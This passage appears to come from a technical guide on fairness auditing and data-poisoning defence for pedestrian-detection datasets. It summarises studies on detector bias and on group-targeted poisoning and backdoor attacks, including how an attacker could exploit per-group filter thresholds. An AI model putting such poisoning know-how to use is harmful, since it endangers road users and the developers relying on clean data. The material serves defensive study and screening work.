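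Suppose labels are missing for 500 of 10,000 adults and 120 of 800 children. The rates are 5% and 15%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{800}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.025,$$

or 7.5 to 12.5 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the children, so checking more adults would hardly help. The formula also assumes that every child is an independent case. If the 800 are really 80 children who each appear in ten frames, and the adults repeat in the same way, the interval could be as wide as plus or minus 8 points.

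For people who do have a box, the team can compare its accuracy. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the original and the careful box share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

A difference between two groups' average IoU can indicate that annotators drew one group's boxes less carefully, but it also depends on box size. The same error of a few pixels lowers the IoU more for a small box, so children, whose boxes are smaller, get lower scores even when annotators are equally careful.

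### The miss-rate gap

The third measurement needs a detector. A reference model trained on other data shows which people are hard to detect in these images. A trial model trained on the suspect data shows what this dataset teaches. For each group, the miss rate is

$$M_g = \frac{FN_g}{TP_g + FN_g},$$

where $TP_g$ is the number of people from the group whom the detector finds and $FN_g$ is the number whom it misses. The miss-rate gap between groups $g$ and $h$ is $M_g - M_h$. It is the driving counterpart of equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that requires people who should get a positive result to get it equally often in every group. Here the positive result is detection, and everyone who is really there should get it.

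Demographic parity, another common criterion, requires positive results to be equally frequent in every group, whether or not they are correct. This makes some sense for choosing whom to interview for a job, but not for detecting pedestrians. If the criterion applied to the number of detections, a car would have to report as many children as adults, even on a street with no children. Li and colleagues point out that it is the same as equal opportunity when the rate is calculated only among people who are present. False alarms can't be included in the comparison, because an object mistaken for a person, such as a rubbish bin, doesn't belong to an age group.

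The test labels need an audit first. Suppose 680 of the 800 children in the test set have labels and the detector misses 68 of those, for a measured miss rate of 10%. If it also misses 90 of the 120 unlabelled children, the true rate is 158 out of 800, or nearly 20%.

A team should also fix the detector's confidence threshold, the minimum score at which it reports a person, before comparing groups, because the gap between groups can change with the threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found that one detector missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in a walking pose, by 2.9 percentage points at a threshold of 0.25 and by 10.8 at 0.75.

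### Comparing like with like

A gap between groups may come from differences in where people were located rather than from group membership. The table uses invented numbers to split the earlier example by distance.

| Distance | Adults | Labels missing | Children | Labels missing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 400 | 20 (5%) | 3 points |
| 30 m or more | 2,000 | 340 (17%) | 400 | 100 (25%) | 8 points |
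| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 800 | 120 (15%) | 10 points |

The overall gap is larger than the gap at either distance because more of the children are far away, where annotators miss more people of any age. To remove this effect, the team gives both groups the same mix of conditions:

$$\text{adjusted gap} = \sum_s w_s\,(M_{g,s} - M_{h,s})$$

Here $s$ runs over the conditions, $w_s$ is the weight of condition $s$, and $M$ can be a miss rate or a missing-label rate. With half the weight on each distance, the gap is 5.5 points. The other 4.5 points are still a problem for the children, but the remedy for them is better labels for everyone at long range.

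The same adjustment works for occlusion and light. Matching by height in pixels, however, would hide part of the danger. A 1 m child at 20 m and a 1.7 m adult at 34 m are both 60 pixels high. Comparing them helps explain why a detector misses the child, but it leaves out that the car has 14 m less in which to stop.

### What studies of pedestrian detectors found

Research on this question is recent. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brandao in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. But Li and colleagues note that the study covered only traditional detection techniques.

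Wilson and colleagues reported a gap by skin tone in the same year. At a strict IoU threshold of 0.75, eight detectors had an average precision of 67% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 56% for darker-skinned ones. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the figures were 92% and 91%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. Removing partly hidden people didn't close the gap.

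The sample was small. Only 100 people in the validation images had darker skin, and by the researchers' own calculation a precision measured on so few could be off by 17 points. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The researchers found some reassurance in the fact that the gap appeared in every model, but all the models faced the same 100 people, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. At night the gap was reversed, although this result rests on just 15 darker-skinned people. (Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study for a gap of 2.8 points in low light, but that was the overall gap for a model trained on BDD100K.)

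Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on much more data. The table gives average miss rates from the final version of their study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

| Comparison | Miss rate, first group | Miss rate, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults, all images | 43.9% | 23.8% | 20.1 points |
| Children and adults, day | 41.3% | 18.8% | 22.5 points |
| Children and adults, night | 63.2% | 37.7% | 25.5 points |
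| Women and men, day | 17.3% | 17.2% | 0.1 points |
| Women and men, night | 36.6% | 33.2% | 3.4 points |
| Darker and lighter skin, all images | 29.7% | 30.2% | −0.4 points |

The age gap is the most convincing result. It was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap is larger when day and night images are analysed separately than when they are combined, because a smaller share of children than adults appeared in the difficult night-time images.

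Li and colleagues suggest that children's small bounding boxes explain much of the gap, but they didn't compare children and adults at equal distance. They also excluded anyone less than 50 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, this removes a 1 m child beyond 24 m but a 1.7 m adult only beyond 41 m. The children in the test were therefore probably closer on average than the adults, and the gap at equal distance may be larger.

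To check whether the shortage of children affected the result, the researchers removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data. The gap in miss rate between children and adults barely changed, which is expected because a random subset of adults has about the same miss rate as the full set. The check doesn't show whether adding more children to the training data would narrow the gap.

The 2023 version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 points more often than lighter-skinned people, but in the final version the average gap is close to zero and slightly in the other direction. News outlets covered the earlier finding, and OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) recorded it in a database of AI risks. Both versions count the same 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, so new photographs can't explain the change.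 Wilson's labelled training set has the same counts, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence.

The detectors also differed from one another, despite the near-zero average. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but those differences weren't significant. On this evidence, a team should measure the skin-tone gap for its own detector rather than assume one in either direction.

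The result for rain is weaker still. The average age gap in miss rates was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three detectors no longer had a significant gap, but the sample was probably too small for their gaps to reach significance. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 of them.

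Region may matter too, though these tests didn't isolate its effect. On the American images with skin-tone labels, the pedestrian-specific detectors missed 43% to 65% of people, while the general-purpose ones missed 3% to 8%. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors were trained on CityPersons, a dataset of European streets. The move to American streets or the cameras may therefore explain some of the difference.

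### Newer detectors and driving language models

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, released in 2025, on images from 31 European cities. They compared pedestrians by pose instead of age or skin tone, which let them label 194,909 people automatically from the positions of their joints. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people in a walking pose. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from behind. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 5 points for an eye, ear or the nose. When the researchers kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, every gap stayed in the same direction and was similar in size, so small images don't explain the gaps.

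The study doesn't cover wheelchair users, but its result for hidden legs is a reason to test this group separately, since armrests, wheels or a blanket can hide the lower body.

After a car detects a pedestrian, it must still decide whether to stop. Yoldas and colleagues tested four general-purpose language models that could make this decision. They had another model describe real driving images of pedestrians about to cross, then removed any mention of gender. For each of the 3,157 descriptions they kept, they created copies that differed only in a personal characteristic. All four models stopped less often for a pedestrian described as "paralysed". Llama-3.1 stopped in 95% of those cases and in more than 99% for every other disability label. Qwen-3 stopped in only 10% of them, against a median of about 70% across all groups. It also stopped for 61% of women and for 92% of pedestrians whose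 gender was described as unclear or not mentioned.

The method is strong because it changes only the person in the description. The image test is weaker because the researchers couldn't do this with photographs, so they compared each model's stopping decisions with its own classification of the pedestrian. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classified as "fair white" and for none it classified as having very dark skin, but differences between the scenes may explain part of this gap. GPT-4o refused to classify people by such characteristics, so the researchers couldn't include it in the image test. None of the models controlled a car, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

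These biases come from the models' earlier training, so a team has to test a pretrained model for bias before building on it. Counting people in the team's driving data won't reveal these biases.

### What can be done before training

Targeted collection is the most direct remedy. In the example with 800 children and 10,000 adults, raising the children's share to 15% requires about 965 more children. A team can search its unlabelled recordings for them or send cars past schools at the right time of day. Staging scenes is faster but less realistic, since a student using a borrowed wheelchair is unlikely to move like the woman in DREDF's example. None of the studies above added people from a rare group and retrained the detector, so they don't show how much the miss rate would fall.

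Relabelling suits groups that appear in the images but are missing from the labels. The team should search for unlabelled adults too, or adults will become the group with more missing labels. The tests on KITTI's pedestrians showed that detectors overlook some unlabelled people and that careless relabelling can add more errors than it removes, so the new labels need another manual audit.

Reweighting makes each example from a group count more during training. Wilson and colleagues multiplied the training loss for darker-skinned pedestrians by a weight and trained ten models for each setting. The table gives average precision under the strict criterion.

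| Weight | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 points |

A weight of 3 helped both groups but closed only about a fifth of the gap. Even this reduction is uncertain, because the precision for darker-skinned people varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs. Reweighting also requires an attribute label for each person it affects, and it multiplies the influence of wrong labels and of any poisoned data in the group, so it should come after relabelling.

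Adding data from another source can shrink one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general-purpose YOLOv12 further on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between people with their legs together and people in a walking pose fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points. A check of leg position alone would have missed that the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

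Synthetic data can supply scenes that would be dangerous or slow to record. The simulated dataset X-World contains 72,000 images with wheelchairs and canes, but Liu and colleagues caution that simulations often lack the complexity of real streets. Li and colleagues propose varying the brightness and contrast of images of under-represented groups, though they have not tested this. A team that tries either method should test the trained model on real images, because a model can learn to recognise simulated wheelchair users and still miss real ones.

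For models that learn from text, Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal characteristics from scene descriptions, since the models tended to stop more often when the descriptions left them out. The image-description model they used mentioned gender 258 times in 3,346 scenes without being prompted to. Gender is easy to leave out because a car doesn't need it. Deleting "wheelchair user" is riskier, because the model may also use the phrase to infer that the person needs more time to cross or can't get back onto a high kerb.

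## What fairness metrics reveal about poisoning, and whom poison filters remove

An attacker can poison training data to widen the fairness gap between two groups. Researchers have shown this mostly on tables of personal records and photographs of faces, not on road scenes, but their experiments are still useful for judging whether a fairness gap can expose poisoning. Filters that remove poison can also widen this gap, even without an attacker.

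### Attacks aimed at a group

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed poisons that make a classifier favour one group over another. The attacker takes clean records from a group $u$ to be harmed and a group $p$ to be favoured, and looks for the poisoned record $x_c$ that maximises

$$\sum_{k \in u} \ell(x_k, +1, \theta^{*}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in p} \ell(x_j, -1, \theta^{*}).$$

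Here $\theta^{*}$ is the model after training on data that includes $x_c$, $+1$ is the favourable outcome, and $\lambda$ corrects for the difference in group sizes. The loss $\ell$ is high when the model's prediction differs from the given label, so a high total means the model predicts the favourable outcome for $p$ but not for $u$.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) took samples that resemble the target group, gave them a wrong label and added them to the training data. They chose the groups either by annotations, such as age and race, or by clustering embeddings. The attack in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) copies real records for which the model's prediction doesn't follow group membership, and relabels the copies so that their labels do. For example, it might copy the record of a woman with a good credit prediction and label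 the copy as bad credit.

| Attack | Data | Poison added | Harm to the group | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solans and colleagues | COMPAS: 6,167 criminal records, used to predict re-arrest | 5% to 30% | Gaps between groups grow with the amount of poison | Falls less than fairness does |
| Jagielski and colleagues, faces | UTKFace: 7,000 training photographs | About 38 photographs (0.5%) | Accuracy down 38.5 points on average in the five worst-hit groups | Down 2.9 points outside the group |
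| Jagielski and colleagues, objects | CIFAR-10: 25,000 training photographs | About 180 photographs (0.7%) | Down 61.6 points on average in the five worst-hit groups | Down 1.3 points outside the group |
| Chan and Tong | Three tables of 800 to 5,771 records | One poisoned record per clean one | Largest gap in error rates between men and women up 16 to 83 points | Accuracy down 4 to 42 points |

The last attack would be easy to notice, because in the results above half of the training set is poisoned and accuracy fell by more than 20 points in most cases. Chan and Tong, however, describe the attack as needing a small fraction of poisoned data. Solans's attack is also easier to notice when the attacker doesn't know the target model, since accuracy then became erratic above about 20% poison.

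The results of Jagielski and colleagues are more worrying because the attacks used so little poison and hardly affected anyone outside the targeted groups. However, the results somewhat overstate the attacks' typical effect, because the averages cover only the five groups that suffered most, and some groups were tiny. In one case, accuracy for people over 60 whom the dataset classes as Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%. The worst result for annotated groups in that experiment was a loss of exactly 40 points at all three poisoning strengths, which suggests that it rests on a handful of test photographs.

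### What carries over to driving

In Chan and Tong's experiments, the model received each person's gender as an input. A pedestrian detector has to infer from pixels that somebody uses a wheelchair, which seems to make an attack harder. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and celebrity photographs. For a group making up 3% of the training data, flipping two thirds of its labels lowered the model's accuracy on that group by up to 80 points on the census records, but only up to about 35 on the comments and 25 on the photographs.

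Very small groups were also hard to poison. On the photographs, groups of fewer than 500 images lost 6 to 12 points on average, while groups of more than 10,000 lost about 63. The model apparently didn't generalise from a few false labels to the whole group. If this holds for detectors, it would be harder for an attacker to make a car overlook wheelchair users than adults in dark coats. But the 38 photographs in Jagielski's attack show that small groups aren't always safe. Jagielski's best results came from clusters of similar embeddings, whereas Gupta's averages cover groups defined by annotations.

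Larger models were generally more vulnerable, at least for medium-sized groups. The clearest example is a group of 314 comments, on which a small language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. The effect was weaker for photographs. Gupta and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability to memorisation, since a model with more capacity can learn a separate rule for a small group without changing its answers for everyone else.

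All these attacks change a classifier's output. The equivalent attack on a pedestrian detector would delete or shrink the bounding boxes around pedestrians of one group, but none of the studies tested this.

### A gap as a warning sign

Comparing suppliers or deliveries is useful. Suppose a careful re-annotation finds 200 wheelchair users in each of two suppliers' data. Supplier A left 20 of them without a box and supplier B left 60, although both missed about 5% of adults on foot. Supplier B's miss rate for wheelchair users is 20 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 28, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

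The gap could still have an innocent cause. Supplier B may have driven mostly at dusk, or its labeling instructions may have classed wheelchairs as vehicles. A team that compares 20 suppliers on 10 groups should also expect about 10 of the 200 comparisons to look significant at the 5% level by chance. The gap is still a reason to open supplier B's files and check whether the missing boxes share an annotator, a date or an object such as a yellow square.

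*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows what a fairness gap can reveal about poisoning and what it can miss. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict income from census records, constrained to correctly identify about the same share of high earners among men and women. They then added poison equal to 10% of the clean data.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
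|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.7% | 3.7 points |
| Poisons marked as men | 79.6% | 19.6 points |
| Poisons marked as women | 76.9% | 3.4 points |

When the poisons were marked as men, accuracy fell by only 2 points but the gap grew fivefold, so a team that watched only accuracy could easily have missed the attack. The gap didn't grow when the poisons were marked as women, and the only sign of the attack was the drop in accuracy.

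A backdoor can leave neither sign, because clean test data doesn't contain the trigger. Unlike a clean-label backdoor, a dirty-label backdoor may still leave a gap in label quality if the people who carry the trigger mostly belong to one group, such as road workers in yellow jackets.

The team also has to compare the right groups. On the face photographs, with a smaller model and two poisoned samples for every clean member of the targeted group, Jagielski's attacks on embedding clusters lowered accuracy by 33.5 points for the five worst-hit groups, compared with 19.2 points when groups were defined by race and age. In driving data, a cluster might be people with umbrellas seen from behind, a group that no ordinary fairness audit would include. Clustering the people in a trusted test set and comparing miss rates across the clusters would cover some of these cases. The test set still has to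 come from a different source than the training data.

### Using fairness to find the poison

None of these studies measured how many attacks a fairness gap would detect on its own, or how often it would raise a false alarm. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set could reveal subpopulation attacks, but didn't test this. A defence by Xu and colleagues comes closest to a test, using fairness to choose between possible sets of poisons.

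The method handles each combination of class and group separately, for example women with high incomes. It finds the direction in which these records vary most, as spectral signatures do, and proposes the most extreme tenth at either end as possible poison. It then retrains the classifier without each proposed set and calculates a score on clean validation data:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - 3\sum_j \max(0,\; g_j - \tau)$$

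Here $g_j$ is the unfairness towards group $j$, and $\tau$ is the amount the team tolerates. The program deletes the set whose removal gives the highest score, then repeats the search.

Searching group by group helps because the poison makes up a larger share of a small group than of the whole dataset. Let $K$ be the number of clean samples per poisoned one, $d$ the distance between the centres of the two, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of the clean samples in any direction. Xu and colleagues prove, for clean data with a normal distribution, that poisons score higher on average if

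$$\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{(K+1)^2}{K-1}.$$

With 100 poisons among 10,000 pedestrians, $K$ is 100 and the poisons must lie about 10 standard deviations from the centre. If all 100 are among 500 wheelchair users and the search covers only that group, $K$ is 5 and 3 standard deviations are enough.

In the census experiment, the defence reduced the gap from 19.6 to 4.8 points and restored accuracy to 80.8%. It did equally well against an adaptive version of the attack that kept the poisons close to the centre of their own group. These results are encouraging, but they measure the accuracy and fairness of the retrained model, not how many of the deleted records were poisoned. Each round also requires training a new model for every proposed set, which means eight models with two classes and two groups. That takes little compute for a linear classifier but a great deal for a camera detector.

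### When closing a gap helps the attacker

A team can try to close a gap by reweighting even if it doesn't know who belongs to the disadvantaged group. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model, then trains a second with the samples the first got wrong repeated many times. Those samples often include members of rare groups, but they often include poisons too.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are the rarest group, using a model that classifies people as blond or not blond. They poisoned 1% of the images with a dirty-label backdoor. Just Train Twice selected 99.9% of the poisons for repetition, along with 96.7% of the blond men and 9.8% of everyone else. The backdoor then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisons out of the repeated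 set. On a smaller dataset of birds, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.5% to 20.4%.

Training a model to satisfy a fairness constraint carries a similar risk. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), models trained this way on census records fitted the poisoned data better than an unconstrained model. Meeting the constraint requires giving small groups more weight in training, and a few false labels make up a larger share of a small group's data.

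### Which groups outlier detectors flag

Some anomaly detectors flag small groups too rarely, even though they look for rare samples. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), Ding, Xi and Akoglu tested four detectors on simulated data. They started with two groups of 1,000 samples, made 5% or 10% of each group true outliers, then distorted one group in four ways.

The four detectors were an isolation forest, an autoencoder, local outlier factor (LOF) and FairOD. LOF compares the density of the data around a sample with the density around its neighbours. FairOD is an autoencoder with extra loss terms that push it to flag both groups at the same rate and to find the same share of true outliers in each. The driving examples in the table are analogies and were not part of the study.

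| Change to one group | Possible driving example | Effect on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% of its samples removed | Few wheelchair users | Isolation forest and, to a lesser degree, the autoencoder flag too many clean members; LOF flags fewer; FairOD stays even |
| Some of its true outliers removed | Most of the poison lies in other groups | All four detectors have lower precision |
| Noisier measurements | People filmed in poor light | Little effect if the outliers form a cluster; more false alarms if they are scattered |
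| Group split into small clusters | Manual wheelchairs, powered chairs and scooters | LOF and the autoencoder raise many false alarms, FairOD also raises more, isolation forest only slightly more |

The isolation forest and LOF give different results for a small group because the isolation forest measures rarity across the whole dataset, while LOF measures it locally. A group with fewer samples is sparser, so the isolation forest's random cuts isolate its members sooner. LOF compares each member with neighbours that are just as sparse, so no member stands out, including the true outliers.

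No detector was fair in every setting. Ding and colleagues point out that the same differences between groups can exist naturally, so careful data collection doesn't guarantee a fair detector. The study used 15 invented features instead of images, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanisms than for estimating the size of the effect on road scenes, which a team would have to measure on its own data.

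### What filters cost small groups

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 crops of people, of which 500 show wheelchair users. A filter removes 2,000 crops, 150 of which show wheelchair users.

| | Wheelchair users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Crops before filtering | 500 | 99,500 |
| Crops removed | 150 | 1,850 |
| Share of the group removed | 30% | 1.9% |
| Crops left | 350 | 97,650 |

The removal-rate gap is 28 percentage points. If the filter had dropped crops at random, the group would have lost about 10 crops. Instead, the group's share of the dataset falls from 0.50% to 0.36%. A report that the filter removed only 2% of the data would sound harmless because it would not show this loss.

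A large gap doesn't by itself show that the filter is wrong, because somebody may have poisoned this group in particular. If a review finds that 120 of the 150 removed crops are poisoned, the filter wrongly removed only 30 of the group's 380 clean crops, or 8%. The review takes about 75 minutes at 30 seconds per crop.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured what such losses do to a model. They used EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes training samples whose gradients are unlike those of other samples. EPIc removed the poisons and the rarest group's images at similar rates, and eventually removed most of both. The researchers then ran it again with a rule that it must never remove a genuine member of a rare group. These are the results for the backdoor attack on a tenth of CelebA:

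| | EPIc as designed | EPIc with rare groups exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on the worst-off group | 40.5% | 54.8% |
| Attack success rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The 14-point loss didn't show up in overall accuracy. Keeping the rare images reduced security by almost nothing, so removing them wasn't necessary to stop this attack. On the bird photographs the loss was smaller, between 3 and 7 points, and with only three runs per setting it was within the variation between runs. A real team couldn't copy the exemption exactly, because it wouldn't know which images were genuine, as the researchers did, and an attacker would try to disguise poisons as members of the exempt group.

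Other defences have similar side effects. In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) evaluated several and found that many improve robustness but reduce fairness. They proposed a metric for this harm and recommended that developers report it when testing any defence. In a later version on deep-learning models, Baracaldo, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) warn again that a defence can worsen performance on some groups. *FR-Train* (2020) also reports that cleaning the data before training a model for fairness doesn't always help and can lower both accuracy and fairness.

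In the worst case, a filter removes the targeted group's clean samples and keeps the poison. TRIM, a defence that Jagielski and colleagues tested, trains a model, drops the samples with the highest loss and repeats. If poisons outnumber a group's clean samples, the model learns the attacker's label for that group. The clean samples then have the highest loss, so TRIM drops them. This happened in a synthetic example with 20 clean points and 30 poisons. On the face photographs, with two poisons for every clean member of the target group, TRIM reduced the damage for 50% of the groups and increased it for 37%, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of poisons.

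### A separate threshold for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each group, so that every group loses the same share of its crops, would close the removal-rate gap. At 2%, the filter in the example would remove 10 crops of wheelchair users and 1,990 of everyone else.

An attacker who knows this rule has a reason to hide poisons among the crops of wheelchair users. Suppose they add 50 poisoned crops to the group, making 550, and the old single threshold would have caught all 50. The new rule removes only 11 crops from the group, so at least 39 poisons stay in the data however well the detector ranks them. That could be enough for the attack to work, since the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10 needed only 25 images. The attacker may not need pictures of wheelchair users, because if the group tags come from the same supplier as the images, a false tag on a picture of an adult on foot moves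 it under the more lenient threshold.

It is better to equalise the false positive rate by setting each group's threshold so that 2% of the group's trusted, clean crops score above it. The filter can then remove all 50 poisons if they score high enough. Poisons among wheelchair users can still look more unusual than those among adults on foot without being removed, because the threshold for wheelchair users has to be higher. The threshold is also uncertain when the trusted set is small. With 50 trusted crops of wheelchair users, 2% is a single crop, so one unusual crop can determine the threshold.

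Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest balancing the trusted sets of ASSET and confusion training across groups too, though they didn't test this.

A team that uses group thresholds should assign the group tags itself and apply the other checks more strictly where the anomaly filter is lenient. For a group this small, one person can look at all 550 crops in less than five hours, at 30 seconds each. This would find missing boxes and visible triggers but probably not faint noise like that in the Narcissus images.

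## Deciding what to remove and showing that the screening worked

Most flagged samples are clean, and many of them show rare road users, so a team shouldn't delete every flagged sample. It also has to test its detectors, because a report of no poisoned samples could mean either that the dataset is clean or that the detectors missed them all.

### From flag to decision

When a check flags a sample, the team moves it into quarantine, a separate store that training programs can't read. The team keeps the original file, the label, the lineage record and the reason for the flag. Deleting the file immediately would destroy evidence of its origin, and the team couldn't restore it if the flag was a mistake.

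People who didn't label the sample then review it. An annotator who deleted a box on purpose will defend the deletion, and an honest one who misread the instructions will probably misread them again. Reviewers should draw their own boxes before they see the existing ones. The team can also mix in samples known to be clean or altered to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

If the reviewers suspect tampering, the team uses the lineage record to check everything else the same annotator, car or program handled. The team then decides whether to keep, relabel or remove each sample.

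| What the review and the trace find | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unusual scene, correct label, nothing suspicious about the source | Keep it, and record the review so that the next screening doesn't repeat it |
| Wrong label on an intact image, with no pattern across the source | Relabel it, and have a second person check the new label |
| Wrong labels that recur with the same object or pattern | Relabel from a recording the team trusts, or remove; investigate the source |
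| Altered image or scan | Restore the signed original if there is one, otherwise remove |
| Real object that appears unusually often with one label | Keep it if the scene is genuine, and add counterexamples |
| Reviewers can't agree | Leave it in quarantine; if it shows a rare group, get another opinion or record a replacement |

Relabelling can turn a dirty-label poison into a useful example. If an attacker adds a yellow square to a pedestrian and deletes their bounding box, restoring the box trains the model to detect pedestrians with yellow squares. Relabelling doesn't work for clean-label poisons.

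### When to discard a whole batch

Removing only the confirmed poisons from a supplier's delivery leaves in place the ones that the screening missed. If reviewers confirm $c$ poisons and the screening finds a share $r$ of that kind, the expected number left is

$$\frac{c\,(1-r)}{r}.$$

If screening confirms 40 poisons with a recall of 95%, about 2 remain in the data. With a recall of 30%, about 93 remain, far more than the 25 images that were enough for the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10.

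The team should remove a whole batch if somebody deliberately tampered with part of it, the same person or program could have altered the rest, and the team can't verify the rest against trusted originals. A high rate of honest mistakes is a reason to relabel the batch instead. If the supplier provided only labels and the carmaker holds signed recordings, the team can discard the labels and keep the recordings. In all these cases, the team should keep the suspect batch in quarantine as evidence.

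### Measuring fairness again

The team has to repeat the fairness measurements after removal because a batch is rarely a random sample of the dataset. A supplier that filmed around schools at dusk might provide 20% of the people in the dataset but half of the children at night. The removal-rate gap shows the uneven loss from removing its batch, and the team can then film replacement footage.

Label quality should also be measured again. If the discarded batch contained the images whose boxes were deleted, the missing-label rate for the affected group should fall. If it doesn't, boxes are also missing elsewhere in the data.

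To see how the removal affects a model, the team can train one model on the screened data and another on the original data minus the same number of randomly chosen samples. The team can then compare the two models' miss rates for each group on test data from a different source, which separates the effect of losing these particular samples from the effect of having less data. Training each model several times would be sensible, because differences between runs can be as large as the effect of the removal.

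### Planting test poisons

A team can measure recall directly if it knows where some of the poison is. A separate group plants test poisons and keeps a secret list of them, while the screening team works as usual. The test poisons are harmless only if the planters use the list to remove every one before anyone trains a model that could reach a car.

Suppose that the screening finds 285 of 300 planted poisons. The recall is $\hat p = 0.95$, and its 95% interval (by Wilson's formula, with $n = 300$ and $z = 1.96$) is

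$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

or about 92% to 97%. This result holds only for the kinds of poison planted, in the proportions planted. The invented breakdown below adds up to the same 285.

| Kind of test poison | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted boxes | 150 | 150 | 100% | 98–100% |
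| Visible patches with false labels | 100 | 98 | 98% | 93–99% |
| Clean-label changes | 50 | 37 | 74% | 60–84% |
| All | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92–97% |

Planting equal numbers of each kind of poison would have lowered the expected overall recall to about 91% with the same detectors. A team should therefore report recall for each kind separately. It should also test adaptive poisons, made by people who know how the filters work.

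Two mistakes can make the screening look better than it is. If the planters edit files after the car has signed them, the signature check will catch all 300, and the test won't measure the anomaly detectors. The planters need to insert the poisons by the route a real attacker would use. Re-saving an edited image can also leave compression marks that a detector picks up, so the planters should re-save some clean images with the same software. If the detector flags those too, it is probably responding to the re-saving.

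Detectors that rely on a trial model need groups of poisons that share a trigger. A model won't learn a backdoor from 300 different triggers that appear once each, so the detector would have nothing to find. The planters can instead use three triggers 100 times each, spread over many drives, and destroy the trial model afterwards.

A poisoned sample should count as found only if it stays out of the training data. If detectors flag 285 of 300 poisoned samples but reviewers return 85 of those to the data as clean, the recall of the whole process is 67%.

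### Does the GuardAI pipeline provide such a test?

GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI security for vehicles and drones, has published what it calls a poisoning pipeline. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes 23 programs that each change an image in one way. Some add noise, blur or compression, and others simulate fog, rain or snow. Most have five severity levels. Each program runs in its own software container so that another team can repeat a test exactly. The pipeline then compares four perceptual hashes of the changed image with those of the original and counts the bits that differ.

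This does not yet test poison screening. The pipeline doesn't plant triggers or change labels, and Pikoulis and colleagues report no recall or false positive rate. The pipeline also needs the clean original of every image, which a team screening a supplier's data usually doesn't have.

A small trigger would barely change the hashes, as in a near-duplicate search. The simplest of the four hashes shrinks the image to 8 by 8 cells and records whether each cell is brighter than average. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each cell covers 32,400 pixels, so a 12-by-12-pixel square changes a cell's brightness by at most about one level out of 255.

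A team could still use the containers and add one that inserts a trigger, edits the label and writes the secret list, with severity levels for the trigger's size and visibility. The weather programs could test for false alarms. If a filter passes clean images but flags the same images with simulated fog, it will probably discard images of real fog too.

### Auditing what is left

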